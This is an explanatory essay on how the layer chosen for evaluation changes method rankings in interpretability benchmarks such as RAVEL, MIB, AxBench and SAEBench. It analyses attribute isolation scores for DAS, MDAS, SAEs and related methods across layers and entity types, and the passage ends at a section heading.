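# How the layer chosen for evaluation changes method rankings in attribute-isolation and steering benchmarks

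## The benchmarks, the methods they compare and the layers they test

A large language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and processes them in a series of numbered steps called layers. Interpretability researchers search those vectors for the parts that carry particular concepts, such as the country a city is in or whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. They have many methods for finding and editing these parts, and they use benchmarks to compare the methods on the same data.

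Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, while leaving its other attributes alone. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, includes part of that task alongside multiple-choice questions and two-digit addition. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) ranks variants of a single method, the sparse autoencoder, on eight metrics.

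All of these rankings come from particular layers. Suppose one method wins on benchmark A, which tests layer 10, and a different method wins on benchmark B, which tests layer 20. Those results alone are not enough to compare the two methods, because one may be better than the other, or one may suit early layers and the other late ones.

### Residual stream, site and relative depth

The models in these benchmarks are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which in Llama2-7B, the model in RAVEL, has 4,096 entries. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the token's vector and overwrite nothing:

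$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}$$

This running sum is the residual stream. All attention and MLP outputs must pass through it, so Huang and colleagues treat it as a bottleneck and examine no other activations.

Each method reads or edits a model at a site, which is a layer together with a token position. RAVEL's sites are all at the last token of the entity's name, because a model that processes text from left to right hasn't processed the whole name before then. For the same city task, Mueller and colleagues try two positions, the last token of the city and the last token of the prompt, and at each layer keep whichever scores higher. AxBench's detectors score every token of a passage and then pool the scores.

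The same layer number also corresponds to different depths in different models. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, puts them on a common scale. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but 48% of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

### What each method learns from and what it produces

Every method here takes vectors from a site and returns a direction, or a set of dimensions, that should represent the concept. The methods differ mainly in their training signal.

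Principal component analysis (PCA) needs only the vectors. It returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. It doesn't label any direction as "language" or "country", so a researcher needs a second step to choose among them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns without labels. It encodes each vector as a much longer list of values, called latents, nearly all of which are zero, then rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and active latents. The SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained expand 4,096 dimensions into 16,384 latents. The rebuilt vector is never exact, so an edit made through an SAE carries some error. PCA and the other methods in RAVEL avoid this because they only rotate the vector or leave its axes unchanged.

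In both benchmarks, linear probes learn from labeled vectors, without using the text the model goes on to generate. AxBench's probe finds one direction along which texts with the concept score high and other texts score low. RAVEL's adversarial probe looks for a subspace (a set of directions) whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to recover the attribute.

Difference in means (DiffMean) uses the same sort of labels and no optimisation at all. It averages the vectors from texts with the concept, averages those from texts without it, and subtracts:

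$$w = \overline{h^{+}} - \overline{h^{-}}$$

The result, $w$, serves as a detector and as a steering vector.

Binary masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS) learn from the model's output under an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the model's internal state on one input with its value on another. For example, a researcher might run the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of the vector for Paris with the same part of the vector that the model computed for Tokyo in another sentence. If the model now answers "Asia", the swapped part carried the continent.

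DBM learns an on-off switch for each existing dimension. Switched-on dimensions take their value from Tokyo, and the rest keep their value from Paris. Training adjusts the switches until the swap has the intended effect. The procedure also works on principal components or SAE latents.

DAS does not have to accept the dimensions as it finds them. It learns $k$ new directions, the rows of a matrix $W$, and swaps only what lies along them:

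$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^{\top}W)\,h_{\text{Paris}} + W^{\top}W\,h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The first term keeps Paris's values outside the subspace, and the second brings in Tokyo's values inside it. Ordinary DAS trains $W$ only to make the target attribute change. Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which also trains $W$ to keep the answers to prompts about the other attributes the same as they were for Paris.

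AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. The dot product of a token's vector with the direction must indicate whether the concept is present, and adding the direction to the residual stream must make the model more likely to produce text that contains the concept. Training for steering sends gradients back through all the later layers, which DiffMean and probes don't use.

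Benchmarks can use the same method name for different procedures, and the problem is worst for SAEs. RAVEL uses a linear classifier to pick the latents that predict the attribute. Mueller and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues train a mask over the latents using the outcome of interventions, which gives the SAE much more help. The standard SAE entry in AxBench uses the single latent whose published description supplied the concept, while a variant picks the latent that best separates the labelled training texts. An SAE's score in any of these benchmarks therefore depends on both the autoencoder and how latents are selected, and the selection may account for a good part of the score.

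### Isolation, detection and steering

The benchmarks measure three abilities that are easy to run together.

Attribute isolation tests most strictly for side effects. When a good country feature is swapped from Tokyo to Paris, the model places Paris in Japan but still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". RAVEL scores the intended change and the absence of other changes separately, then averages the two scores. MIB measures both with a single accuracy figure. Half of its test prompts query the attribute under intervention, where the answer should change, and the other half query a different attribute, where the answer should stay the same. SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL among its eight metrics.

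Concept detection does not change the model. For each of 500 concepts per site, Wu and colleagues generated 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. Some test texts are deliberately misleading because they use a related word in another sense. A detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it; guessing gives 0.5. SAEBench has a comparable test, sparse probing, which measures how well one or a few latents predict a label such as a profession or programming language.

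Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha w$$

In AxBench, another language model then grades the response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, namely whether the concept appears, whether the response still follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The size of $\alpha$ matters greatly, and Wu and colleagues try 14 steering factors for each concept. They choose the best factor on half of the instructions and report its result on the other half.

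A method can do well at detection but poorly at isolation or steering, even at the same layer. Detection requires only that the vector contain the information, while isolation and steering also require later layers to use it. A direction that detects a concept perfectly may therefore have no effect when used to steer. This makes the ranking of detectors at layer 20 weak evidence about the ranking of steering methods at that layer, and moving to layer 10 adds further uncertainty.

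### Which layers the benchmarks test

The relative depths in the table are based on the layer counts in the models' public configurations. Some software counts layers from 0, which can shift a relative depth by one layer, or about 0.04 in Gemma-2-2B.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Model (layers) | Layers tested | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Huang and colleagues | Attribute isolation | Llama2-7B (32) | 16 for cities; 7 for other entities | 0.50; 0.22 |
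| MIB, Mueller and colleagues | Attribute isolation; variables in reasoning tasks | Gemma-2-2B (26), Llama-3.1-8B (32), Qwen-2.5-0.5B (24) | Every layer, reported as average and best | Full range |
| AxBench, Wu and colleagues | Concept detection; steering | Gemma-2-2B (26) | 10, 20 | 0.38, 0.77 |
| AxBench | Same | Gemma-2-9B (42) | 20, 31 | 0.48, 0.74 |
| SAEBench, main suite, Karvonen and colleagues | Eight metrics of SAE quality | Gemma-2-2B (26) | 12 | 0.46 |
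| SAEBench, main suite | Same | Pythia-160M (12) | 8 | 0.67 |
| SAEBench, public SAEs | Same metrics except RAVEL | Gemma-2-2B (26) | 5, 12, 19 | 0.19, 0.46, 0.73 |
| SAEBench, public SAEs | Same metrics except RAVEL | Gemma-2-9B (42) | 9, 20, 31 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.74 |

The RAVEL row follows an appendix in which Huang and colleagues state that they chose layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the rest. Their main text says instead that they evaluated every method at all 32 layers and reported the highest score. A search like this compares methods at their own best layers, whereas a fixed choice compares them all at the same layer. In MIB, the exception is a task that asks GPT-2 Small to work out who receives an object in a sentence. Mueller and colleagues intervene there on a handful of attention heads that earlier work had identified, so the task offers no sweep over the residual stream.

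The papers only partly support the idea that benchmarks with SAEs test these layers because ready-made SAEs exist for them. The idea is plausible because an SAE fits only the layer whose vectors it was trained on, and training a large one costs money.

The availability of pretrained SAEs clearly determined which models AxBench uses. Wu and colleagues write that they preferred models with pretrained SAEs to save on training. They drew their concepts from the latent descriptions that the website Neuronpedia publishes for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They treat Gemma-2-9B as the largest usable model because the SAEs for Gemma-2-27B had no public list of descriptions. They give no such reason for their choice of layers. Availability is a plausible explanation for layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which are two of the three layers at which Gemma Scope offers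 SAEs in many sizes. Layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B do not fit this pattern, because the equivalent layers in that model are 5, 12 and 19.

For SAEBench's main suite, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, so they could have chosen any layer. They chose what they call middle layers, although layer 8 of Pythia-160M is two thirds of the way up. In their supplementary test, which uses Gemma Scope, availability determined the layers, because they wanted SAEs ranging from about 16,000 to a million latents and Gemma Scope has that range at only three layers per model. MIB covers every layer but relies on public SAEs, so it has no SAE score for Qwen-2.5.

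### When a change of layer can change a ranking

Evaluating at a different layer nearly always changes the methods' scores, but it may not change their ranking, as an invented example shows.

Method P scores 70 at layer 10 and method Q scores 60. At layer 20 the concept is harder to reach and both methods lose 20 points, so P has 50 and Q has 40. P still leads by 10, so a benchmark at either layer would rank the two the same way.

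Now suppose P again loses 20 points but Q loses only 5. At layer 20, P scores 50 and Q scores 55, so Q now leads. This is a layer-by-method interaction, meaning that the change of layer lowers one method's score more than the other's. An interaction does not always reverse the ranking. If Q loses 15 points, it scores 45, and P still leads, but by 5 points instead of 10.

The same point in symbols: write the score of method $m$ at layer $l$ as

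$$s_{m,l} = \mu + a_m + b_l + c_{m,l}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ the general quality of the method, $b_l$ the effect of the layer on every method alike, and $c_{m,l}$ whatever is peculiar to that method at that layer. The gap between P and Q at layer $l$ is then

$$s_{P,l} - s_{Q,l} = (a_P - a_Q) + (c_{P,l} - c_{Q,l})$$

The shared term $b_l$ cancels, so it cannot affect the order of the methods. The order of two methods reverses only if the interaction terms favour the weaker one by more than its deficit in general quality. A small interaction can therefore reorder methods with nearly equal scores, but overtaking a method that is far ahead requires a much larger one.

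Benchmarks A and B from the opening could both be right if P is the better method at layer 10 and Q is better at layer 20. But real benchmarks rarely differ only in layer. RAVEL and AxBench use different models, measure different abilities, and even select their SAE features differently, so we can learn very little about the effect of depth from a disagreement between them. Isolating how layer affects rankings requires testing the same methods on the same model and task at more than one layer. AxBench does this at two layers in each of two models. MIB covers all layers, though its main results report only the average and maximum across them. The public-SAE test in SAEBench covers three layers per model but compares only SAEs of different sizes. RAVEL's published layer-by-layer curve covers only one method, MDAS, on one attribute, so it can't show whether rankings change with layer.

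## How a city's country, language and continent separate from layer to layer

Because RAVEL scores intended changes and side effects separately, it is a good place to watch attributes separate with depth.

For their city task, Huang and colleagues collected the country, language, continent, latitude, longitude and timezone of 3,552 cities. Each of their 150 prompt templates asks for one attribute. Some are ordinary sentences, and others are fragments of JSON, a data format, with a blank for the model to fill. For Llama2-7B they kept the 800 cities and 90 templates on which the model was most accurate, and it answers 97.1% of the remaining questions correctly. The filter is necessary because no edit can change or preserve a fact that the model doesn't know.

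Each feature is tested on two splits. The Entity split uses cities that never appeared in training, with familiar templates, and the Context split uses familiar cities with new templates.

### One exchange, three questions

Suppose a method has proposed a "country" feature at layer 16. A researcher takes its value at the last token of "Tokyo" in the sentence "Tokyo is a large city" and copies it to the last token of "Paris" in several questions:

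| Question about Paris | Normal answer | Correct answer after exchanging country | Expected answer after exchanging the whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | Japan | Japan |
| Which continent is it on? | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Which language do people speak? | French | French | Japanese |

The correct answers place the city in both Japan and Europe. This contradiction is deliberate because the test checks whether the model keeps the facts in separable parts. Consistent answers would show that the country and continent had changed together.

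Let $E$ be the city in the question (Paris) and $E'$ the city that supplies the new value (Tokyo). $A_E$ is the value of attribute $A$ for city $E$, and $\text{out}(A)$ is the model's answer about attribute $A$ after the exchange. For a feature that should carry $A$, the scores are:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P\big[\text{out}(A) = A_{E'}\big]$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} P\big[\text{out}(B) = B_{E}\big]$$

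$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big]$$

Each $P$ is a share of test cases, and $n$ is the number of attributes (six for cities). Cause is how often the country becomes Japan, and Iso is how often the other five answers stay correct for Paris.

Iso is an average over five attributes, so language makes up only a fifth of the Iso score for country. A country feature that always changed the language but never the other four attributes would get an Iso of 0.8 and, with perfect Cause, a Disentangle score of 0.9. So a high score for country doesn't prove that country and language are separate.

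Exchanging the whole vector can't score much above 0.5, because the edit is the same whichever attribute the researcher is targeting. For a given question, let $c$ be the share of answers that switch to Tokyo's value and $k$ the share that keep Paris's value. If the two cities have different values, no answer can match both, so $c + k \leq 1$. Averaged over the six attributes, the Disentangle score is half of $c + k$, which is at most 0.5. The score can exceed 0.5 only when some pairs of cities share a value. For example, Paris and Rome are both in Europe, so the answer "Europe" counts towards both Cause and Iso.

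In practice this baseline scores below 50%. Huang and colleagues measured 40.5% on unseen entities and 39.5% on unseen templates, averaged over RAVEL's five entity types. A score of 40.5% means that $c + k$ is about 0.81, so roughly a fifth or more of the answers matched neither entity. Making no edit would score nearly 50%, because it fails only on Cause and leaves every other attribute intact, so a useful method has to beat 50%.

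### Country in Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues measured all three scores across layers for MDAS's country feature, using unseen cities. Cause is low in the early layers because the features MDAS learns there don't carry over to new cities. From layer 8, a quarter of the way up, Cause is fairly high, but Iso at that layer is only 0.5, so the exchange changes about half of the answers it should leave alone. By layer 16, Iso has risen to 0.8 and Disentangle is at its highest.

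In their detailed results, Cause at layer 16 is 65.6% and Iso is 82.7%, which average to a Disentangle score of 74.2%. They give no exact Cause for layer 8. If it was about the same as at layer 16, Disentangle at layer 8 was about 58%, which is 8 points more than an edit that does nothing, compared with 24 points more at layer 16. On that assumption, almost all of the improvement between the two layers is in isolation.

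The model has the information well before it becomes separable. Huang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the same token at layer 7. For unseen cities, the classifiers identify the country correctly 78% of the time, the continent 96% and the language 60%. Most cities' countries can thus be read off nine layers before MDAS is best at exchanging the country alone. Country would therefore score well on a detection benchmark at layer 7 but poorly on an isolation benchmark at about the same depth, where it is still badly mixed up with everything else.

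The paper presents the curve under a heading about attributes gradually disentangling across layers, but the curve covers only one attribute, country, isolated by one method, MDAS, in one model. It also comes from a single token position, so it can't show separation elsewhere in the prompt. Language might follow a different curve, and another method might isolate country more easily than MDAS at layer 8, or fail to isolate it at any layer.

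### Pairs that resist separation

Some pairs of city attributes are still hard to separate at layer 16. Huang and colleagues measured how often exchanging one attribute in a pair also changes the other. Country and language tend to change together, as do latitude and longitude. This happens with ordinary DAS and, to a lesser degree, with MDAS, even though MDAS is trained specifically to prevent it. Language and continent can be separated.

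The same pairs are difficult for all five supervised methods in the study: the adversarial probe, binary masking, DAS, and the multi-task versions of masking and DAS. The difficulty is therefore unlikely to come from one method's training objective. But all five methods used the same vectors from the same layer, and four of them trained on the same kind of exchange, so their agreement is weak evidence about layer 8 or layer 24.

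At layer 16, MDAS isolates a city's country better than ordinary DAS but changes it less often. On unseen cities, DAS changes the country 83.8% of the time with an Iso of 30.1%, while MDAS raises Iso to 82.7% and lowers Cause to 65.6%. The tradeoff is worse for language, where MDAS has an Iso of 86.4% and a Cause of 51.7% on unseen cities. On unseen templates, its Iso is 90.3% and its Cause is 20.0%. This last result is closer to doing nothing than to isolating language, because a feature that rarely changes anything will also rarely disturb other attributes.

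Country and language may be hard to separate because they vary together in the training data. People in a Japanese city, for example, probably speak Japanese, so the data contains few examples that a method could use to distinguish them. The model may also use the country to work out the language. If so, an exchange that changed only the country to Japan would still make the model give "Japanese" as the language, because later layers would compute the language from the country. Huang and colleagues describe these changes as seemingly unavoidable ripple effects.

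Latitude and longitude are among the hardest attributes to separate, even though they are the least correlated of the pairs that Huang and colleagues discuss when describing the dataset, so geography can't be the whole explanation. Their answers share a form, since both are numbers from the same set of possible outputs. Wording also links timezone to continent. Most timezone answers begin with the name of a continent, as in "America/Chicago", so an edit that changes the continent is likely to change the timezone too. In one of the paper's results, exchanging the continent feature changed the timezone 62% of the time.

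France goes with French at every layer, so this link can't by itself explain why Iso rises from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Something about how the model arranges the information must also change between those layers.

Cities where most people don't speak the country's main language could help distinguish these explanations. Toronto and Montreal are both in Canada, but most people in Montreal speak French. Swapping a feature that encodes only country between them should change nothing. If the model answered "French" for Toronto after the swap, the feature would have to contain information about language, not just the country from which later layers infer it.

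### The chance level in MIB's version

Mueller and colleagues reduced the city task to three attributes (country, continent and language) and ran it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report a single accuracy figure, which is easy to misread because a method that isolates nothing still scores well above zero.

Half of the questions are about the target attribute and half are about other attributes. A method that does nothing gets only the questions about other attributes right. Exchanging the whole vector, if it works perfectly, gets only the questions about the target attribute right. Both score about 50.

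The exact level depends on how often the two cities share a value. If that happens in a share $q$ of the pairs, both useless strategies score

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}q$$

because half the questions are right by design and the rest are right by coincidence. RAVEL has only six continents, so coincidences should be common for that attribute. If a quarter of the pairs shared a continent, the chance level would be 62.5.

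MIB's results for the whole-vector exchange fit this reasoning. In both models, the exchange's best score at any layer is 62 for continent, compared with 53 to 57 for country and language. Picking the best layer may explain some of the excess over 50. Incomplete exchanges lower the scores at other layers, so the averages over layers range from 45 to 53.

A score of 70 is therefore a weaker result for continent than for country. In Gemma-2-2B, the best DAS score for continent (85) is 23 points above the best whole-vector score. The margin is 14 points for language and 10 for country. By this margin, continent is still the easiest attribute to isolate and country the hardest, but language is only 4 points ahead of country.

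The same caution applies to later work that borrows the test. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), for example, follows MIB's protocol.

### Where country peaks in Gemma-2-2B

Mueller and colleagues publish layer-by-layer curves for the country attribute in Gemma-2-2B and present them as representative of the task. Their results differ between the two kinds of source text they used.

In the first version, the source text is a question about a city. DAS reaches high accuracy at layers 18 and 19, about 70% of the way through the model. Exchanging the whole vector at the last token of the prompt works poorly in the later layers, probably because that token already holds the answer the model is about to give. If the source text asked about Tokyo's language, the exchange could make the model answer "Japanese" to a question about Paris's country.

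In the second version, the source text is a Wikipedia sentence about a city, so it contains no question whose answer could be transferred. Scores follow a similar pattern but are generally lower, and exchanging the whole vector scores around or below 50 at both tokens. DAS improves from the early to the middle layers, where a meaningful signal appears at the last token of the city's name.

The Wikipedia version agrees well with RAVEL. In both, country becomes easier to isolate towards the middle of the model, at the last token of the city's name. Despite the different names, MIB's DAS is also similar to RAVEL's MDAS. Both are trained to keep the original answer when a question concerns another attribute, whereas RAVEL's DAS is not.

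The peak at layers 18 and 19 comes later than RAVEL's. It is probably at the last token of the prompt, because Mueller and colleagues contrast it with the failed exchange of whole vectors at that token. Huang and colleagues examined only the city's name in RAVEL, so they could not have detected a peak at the last token. The layer where country separates may therefore be about halfway up the model at one token and considerably higher at another.

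Mueller and colleagues also write that all five methods score lower on country than on the other attributes. That is true of DAS in both models, but there are exceptions among the best scores. Binary masking in Gemma-2-2B, for example, reaches 65 for country but only 58 for language, so the hardest attribute can depend on the method.

### Continent has no single best layer

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) gives exact scores for continent at every layer. It tests a mixture of factor analysers (MFA) on MIB's city task. MFA divides the space of vectors into regions and describes each region by its centre and a few directions in which vectors vary around that centre. Like an SAE, MFA learns without labels, and a mask then selects the parts that carry the attribute. The paper compares MFA's scores with MIB's scores for masking and for SAEs.

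These are some of their continent scores for Gemma-2-2B:

| Layer | Relative depth | MFA | SAE | Binary masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 74.3 | 44.8 | 58.4 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 82.4 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 69.0 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 71.0 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 82.0 | 71.7 | 68.9 |
| 19 | 0.73 | 84.9 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| 22 | 0.85 | 85.5 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 85.4 | 66.4 | 61.8 |

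For continent, the SAE peaks at layer 16 and MFA at layer 22. Masking peaks at layer 19, but it stays between 68 and 70 from layer 8 to layer 20, apart from a dip at layer 15. MFA also does very well at layer 3, where the SAE scores 54.5. That is below chance, which is at least 58 for six continents if the cities are paired at random. So there isn't one depth at which continent becomes separable in this model. We also can't assign these peaks to a token, because MIB's procedure keeps the better of its two token positions at each layer.

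In the table, the ranking from best to worst reverses completely, from masking, SAE, MFA at layer 8 to MFA, SAE, masking at layer 16. Masking scores the same at both layers, so a general increase in difficulty at layer 8 can't explain the reversal. The effect of the layer depends on the method.

However, the reversal occurs only at layer 8. MFA leads at the other 25 layers, so only a benchmark run at layer 8 would have ranked it last. Shafran and colleagues fit a separate MFA for each layer, so one poor fit could have caused the drop. Repeated runs would be needed to rule that out.

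The order of the SAE and masking is less stable. Masking leads at 20 layers and the SAE at 6, usually by a small margin. The larger gaps are mostly at the ends of the model. Masking leads by nearly 14 points at layer 0, where the SAE's score of 44.8 is worse than doing nothing, and the SAE leads by almost 5 points at layer 25.

In both models, MFA's best scores rank the attributes in the same order as DAS, with continent highest and country lowest. MFA reaches 85.7 for continent, 64.0 for language and 60.0 for country in Gemma-2-2B, and 81.6, 67.3 and 62.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. The country score in Gemma-2-2B is only about 3 points above the best score from exchanging the whole vector, so a method can outperform others on continent at nearly every layer and still barely isolate country.

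### Language in Llama-3.1-8B

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which uses MDAS on RAVEL's six city attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, also looked for the best layer for language. It first tried widely spaced layers, with feature sizes from 32 to 2,048 dimensions, and then searched more closely around the promising ones. The search settled on layer 14, 44% of the way up, which is close to the halfway point where country peaked in Llama2-7B.

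This is weaker evidence than a full curve, because a coarse search can miss a narrow peak between the layers it tries. The training data also contained five pairs about language for every pair about another attribute, which puts more weight on changing the language than on leaving the other attributes unchanged. A different ratio could favour a different layer, particularly if Cause and Iso improve at different depths, as they do for country in Llama2-7B.

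The two studies from 2026 extend the evidence beyond Llama2-7B, but only to models from 2024. Their results support looking at the middle layers first for language and country, though they don't establish that the same depths would be best in a current model. The continent scores also show that the best layer may depend on the method, even within one model.

### What a test at layer 8 would have concluded

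At layer 8 of Llama2-7B, exchanging the country feature often changes the country, but it also spoils half of the answers about other attributes. If Huang and colleagues had tested only this layer, they would naturally have concluded that the model stores a city's country in the same directions as its language and most of its other attributes, and that even MDAS can't separate them.

The results at layer 16 show that this conclusion is too broad. When Iso rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the sum of the error rates on the five other attributes falls from 2.5 to 1.0, a drop of 1.5. Language can account for at most 1.0 of that drop, because a single error rate can't fall by more than 1.0. At least a third of the improvement must therefore come from continent, timezone, latitude or longitude.

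The average doesn't show how much changed for language between layers 8 and 16. Tests of individual pairs show that country and language are still hard to separate at layer 16. A researcher who had seen only layer 8 would have been right to call that pair difficult, but wrong to assume that country was just as hard to separate from the other attributes.

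## How RAVEL ranks methods, and what its choice of layers settles

RAVEL's published ranking covers seven methods and the baseline that exchanges the whole vector. Huang and colleagues tested them all on Llama2-7B with five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The overall score is the unweighted average of the Disentangle scores for the five types. The opening section described six of the methods. The seventh, multi-task binary masking (MDBM), also trains the mask to leave the other attributes alone, as MDAS does for DAS.

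| Method | Training signal | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | Interventions, including side effects | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | Interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDBM | Interventions, including side effects | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Binary masking (DBM) | Interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| SAE | Labels only to pick latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
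| Whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Labels only to pick components | 39.5 | 39.1 |

For the Entity split, Huang and colleagues randomly assigned half of the entities to training, a quarter to development (for tuning) and a quarter to testing. For the Context split, they divided the prompt templates in the same proportions.

The methods rank in almost the same order on both splits. Only masking and the adversarial probe swap places, with masking 3.4 points ahead on one split and 1.1 behind on the other. MDAS ranks first on both, 3.6 points above DAS on unseen entities and 8.3 above it on unseen templates.

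An edit that changes nothing would score about 48 here, because the model answers roughly 95% of the questions correctly. On unseen entities, the SAE and the adversarial probe barely beat that. PCA does worse, with nearly the same score as exchanging the whole vector. For most attributes, PCA scored highest when it exchanged the largest number of components that Huang and colleagues tried, which is close to exchanging the whole vector.

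### Two descriptions of how the layer was chosen

Huang and colleagues describe a search over all layers in their results section, but in their appendix they give layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. They also write in the results section that the reported score is the highest on the test data, but in the appendix that they tuned settings on the development data and ran the test once.

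The two accounts can't refer to separate sets of results, because the overall scores are averages of the per-entity scores in the appendix (PCA's five scores of 38.7, 36.0, 41.3, 43.3 and 38.1 average to 39.5). The README for Huang and colleagues' code doesn't resolve the conflict. It lists the methods and links to a demonstration on TinyLlama, a smaller model, but doesn't give the layers used for the published scores.

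Both descriptions could be true if all seven methods peaked at layer 16 for cities and at layer 7 for the other four types. That would be unlikely, since three methods peaked at three different layers in Gemma-2-2B for the continent attribute alone.

A fixed layer seems more likely, partly because a full search would take so long. One run of the adversarial probe took about an hour at a feature size of 128 dimensions. RAVEL has 23 attributes, so one run per attribute at all 32 layers would take 736 hours, or about a month on a single GPU. Huang and colleagues also tried four feature sizes. They may have searched all the layers with a faster method and then used the layer it selected for the other methods.

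The meaning of the ranking depends on which description is right. If every method ran at its own best layer, a bad choice of layer can't explain the SAE's low score or DAS's second place. But the scores would be somewhat inflated, because the same test data were used both to choose the layer and to measure the result.

If the layers were fixed, the table ranks the methods only at those layers, and it matters which method's results Huang and colleagues used to choose them. MDAS's country feature performs best at layer 16. If they chose that layer from MDAS's curve, the comparison favors MDAS. DAS would still need to gain more than 11 points at another layer to match MDAS on unseen cities. But the SAE is only 0.2 points behind the adversarial probe overall, so a slightly better layer could put it ahead.

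### The order changes with the type of entity

The per-entity scores show several changes of order. These are the results for unseen entities, with the layers given in the appendix:

| Method | Cities (layer 16) | Nobel laureates (layer 7) | Verbs (layer 7) | Physical objects (layer 7) | Occupations (layer 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 73.4 | 60.8 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
| DAS | 62.1 | 55.5 | 51.8 | 61.1 | 51.8 |
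| MDBM | 61.8 | 52.3 | 47.1 | 56.7 | 50.8 |
| DBM | 56.8 | 57.8 | 43.4 | 54.4 | 48.3 |
| SAE | 52.8 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 41.1 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.9 | 55.8 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 46.9 |
| PCA | 38.7 | 36.0 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 38.1 |

MDAS leads DAS by 11.3 points for cities, but DAS leads by 2.3 for verbs. DAS also beats masking everywhere except on Nobel laureates, where masking leads by 2.3. The detailed scores suggest a more ordinary explanation for both reversals than the choice of layer. The results may therefore not mean that MDAS needs a middle layer to show its advantage, even if the appendix is right about the layers.

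MDAS and DAS fail in opposite ways on two verb attributes, the past tense and the third-person singular. When MDAS targets the past tense of an unseen verb, it changes almost nothing, preserving the other attributes 88.4% of the time but changing the past tense only 1.2% of the time. DAS changes almost everything, including the past tense 92.0% of the time, and preserves the other attributes only 11.9% of the time. Both methods therefore score near 50. These two attributes account for all of DAS's lead on verbs, since MDAS is slightly ahead on definition and pronunciation.

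Masking wins on Nobel laureates for a similar reason. It changes a laureate's award year only 0.7% of the time and birth year 0.3% of the time, but it disturbs other attributes so little that it scores 46 on award year and 49 on birth year. DAS also fails to change the years but disturbs other attributes more, so it scores 31 and 37.5. On country of birth, field and gender, which both methods can change, DAS averages 69.6 and masking 64.5. Karvonen and colleagues kept only these three laureate attributes in SAEBench.

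DAS's lead over MDAS on physical objects is just 0.2 points from a single test run, so it's best treated as a tie.

### Why depth can't take the credit

RAVEL evaluates cities at layer 16 and the other four entity types at layer 7, so any difference between the city column and the rest could come from the entities or from the layer. Huang and colleagues publish isolation scores for cities at layer 7 only in MDAS's curve for the country attribute, and they publish none for the other types at layer 16.

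We can at least check how much the ranking of methods varies among the four types that share layer 7. Of the 21 possible pairs of the seven methods, 8 are in opposite orders in the rankings for Nobel laureates and verbs. The ranking for cities, which use a different layer, differs from the ranking for laureates on 5 pairs, from verbs on 3, and from physical objects and occupations on 1 each. On average, the rankings for two layer-7 types differ on 4.3 pairs, while the rankings for cities and a layer-7 type differ on 2.5.

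So changing the entity type can reorder the methods even when the layer stays the same. This doesn't rule out that depth matters too, because the two effects could partly cancel.

Averaging the four layer-7 types also gives nearly the same order as cities; only the SAE and the adversarial probe swap ranks. But MDAS's lead over DAS falls from 11.3 points for cities to 1.8 for the other types, and cities account for about three fifths of its overall lead on unseen entities.

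To separate the two influences, a researcher would test the same entity types at both layers. Let $G(e,l)$ be MDAS's score minus DAS's for entity type $e$ at layer $l$. The published values are $G(\text{city},16) = 11.3$ and $G(\text{verb},7) = -2.3$, which differ by 13.6 points. That difference splits into two parts:

$$13.6 = \underbrace{G(\text{city},16) - G(\text{city},7)}_{\text{change of layer}} + \underbrace{G(\text{city},7) - G(\text{verb},7)}_{\text{change of entity type}}$$

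The unknown is $G(\text{city},7)$. If MDAS still led by about 11 points on cities at layer 7, nearly all of the difference would come from the type of entity, whereas if it trailed by about 2, nearly all would come from the layer. Verbs at layer 16 would also need testing, since depth might matter for cities but not for verbs.

The smallest version of this experiment needs four new results, for MDAS and DAS on cities at layer 7 and on verbs at layer 16. The researcher should retune each method's feature size at the new layer, and repeated runs would show how much of a small gap is noise. They should also report Cause and Iso separately. Otherwise, a method could gain several points at the new layer just by changing the model's outputs less.

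### HyperDAS at sixteen layers

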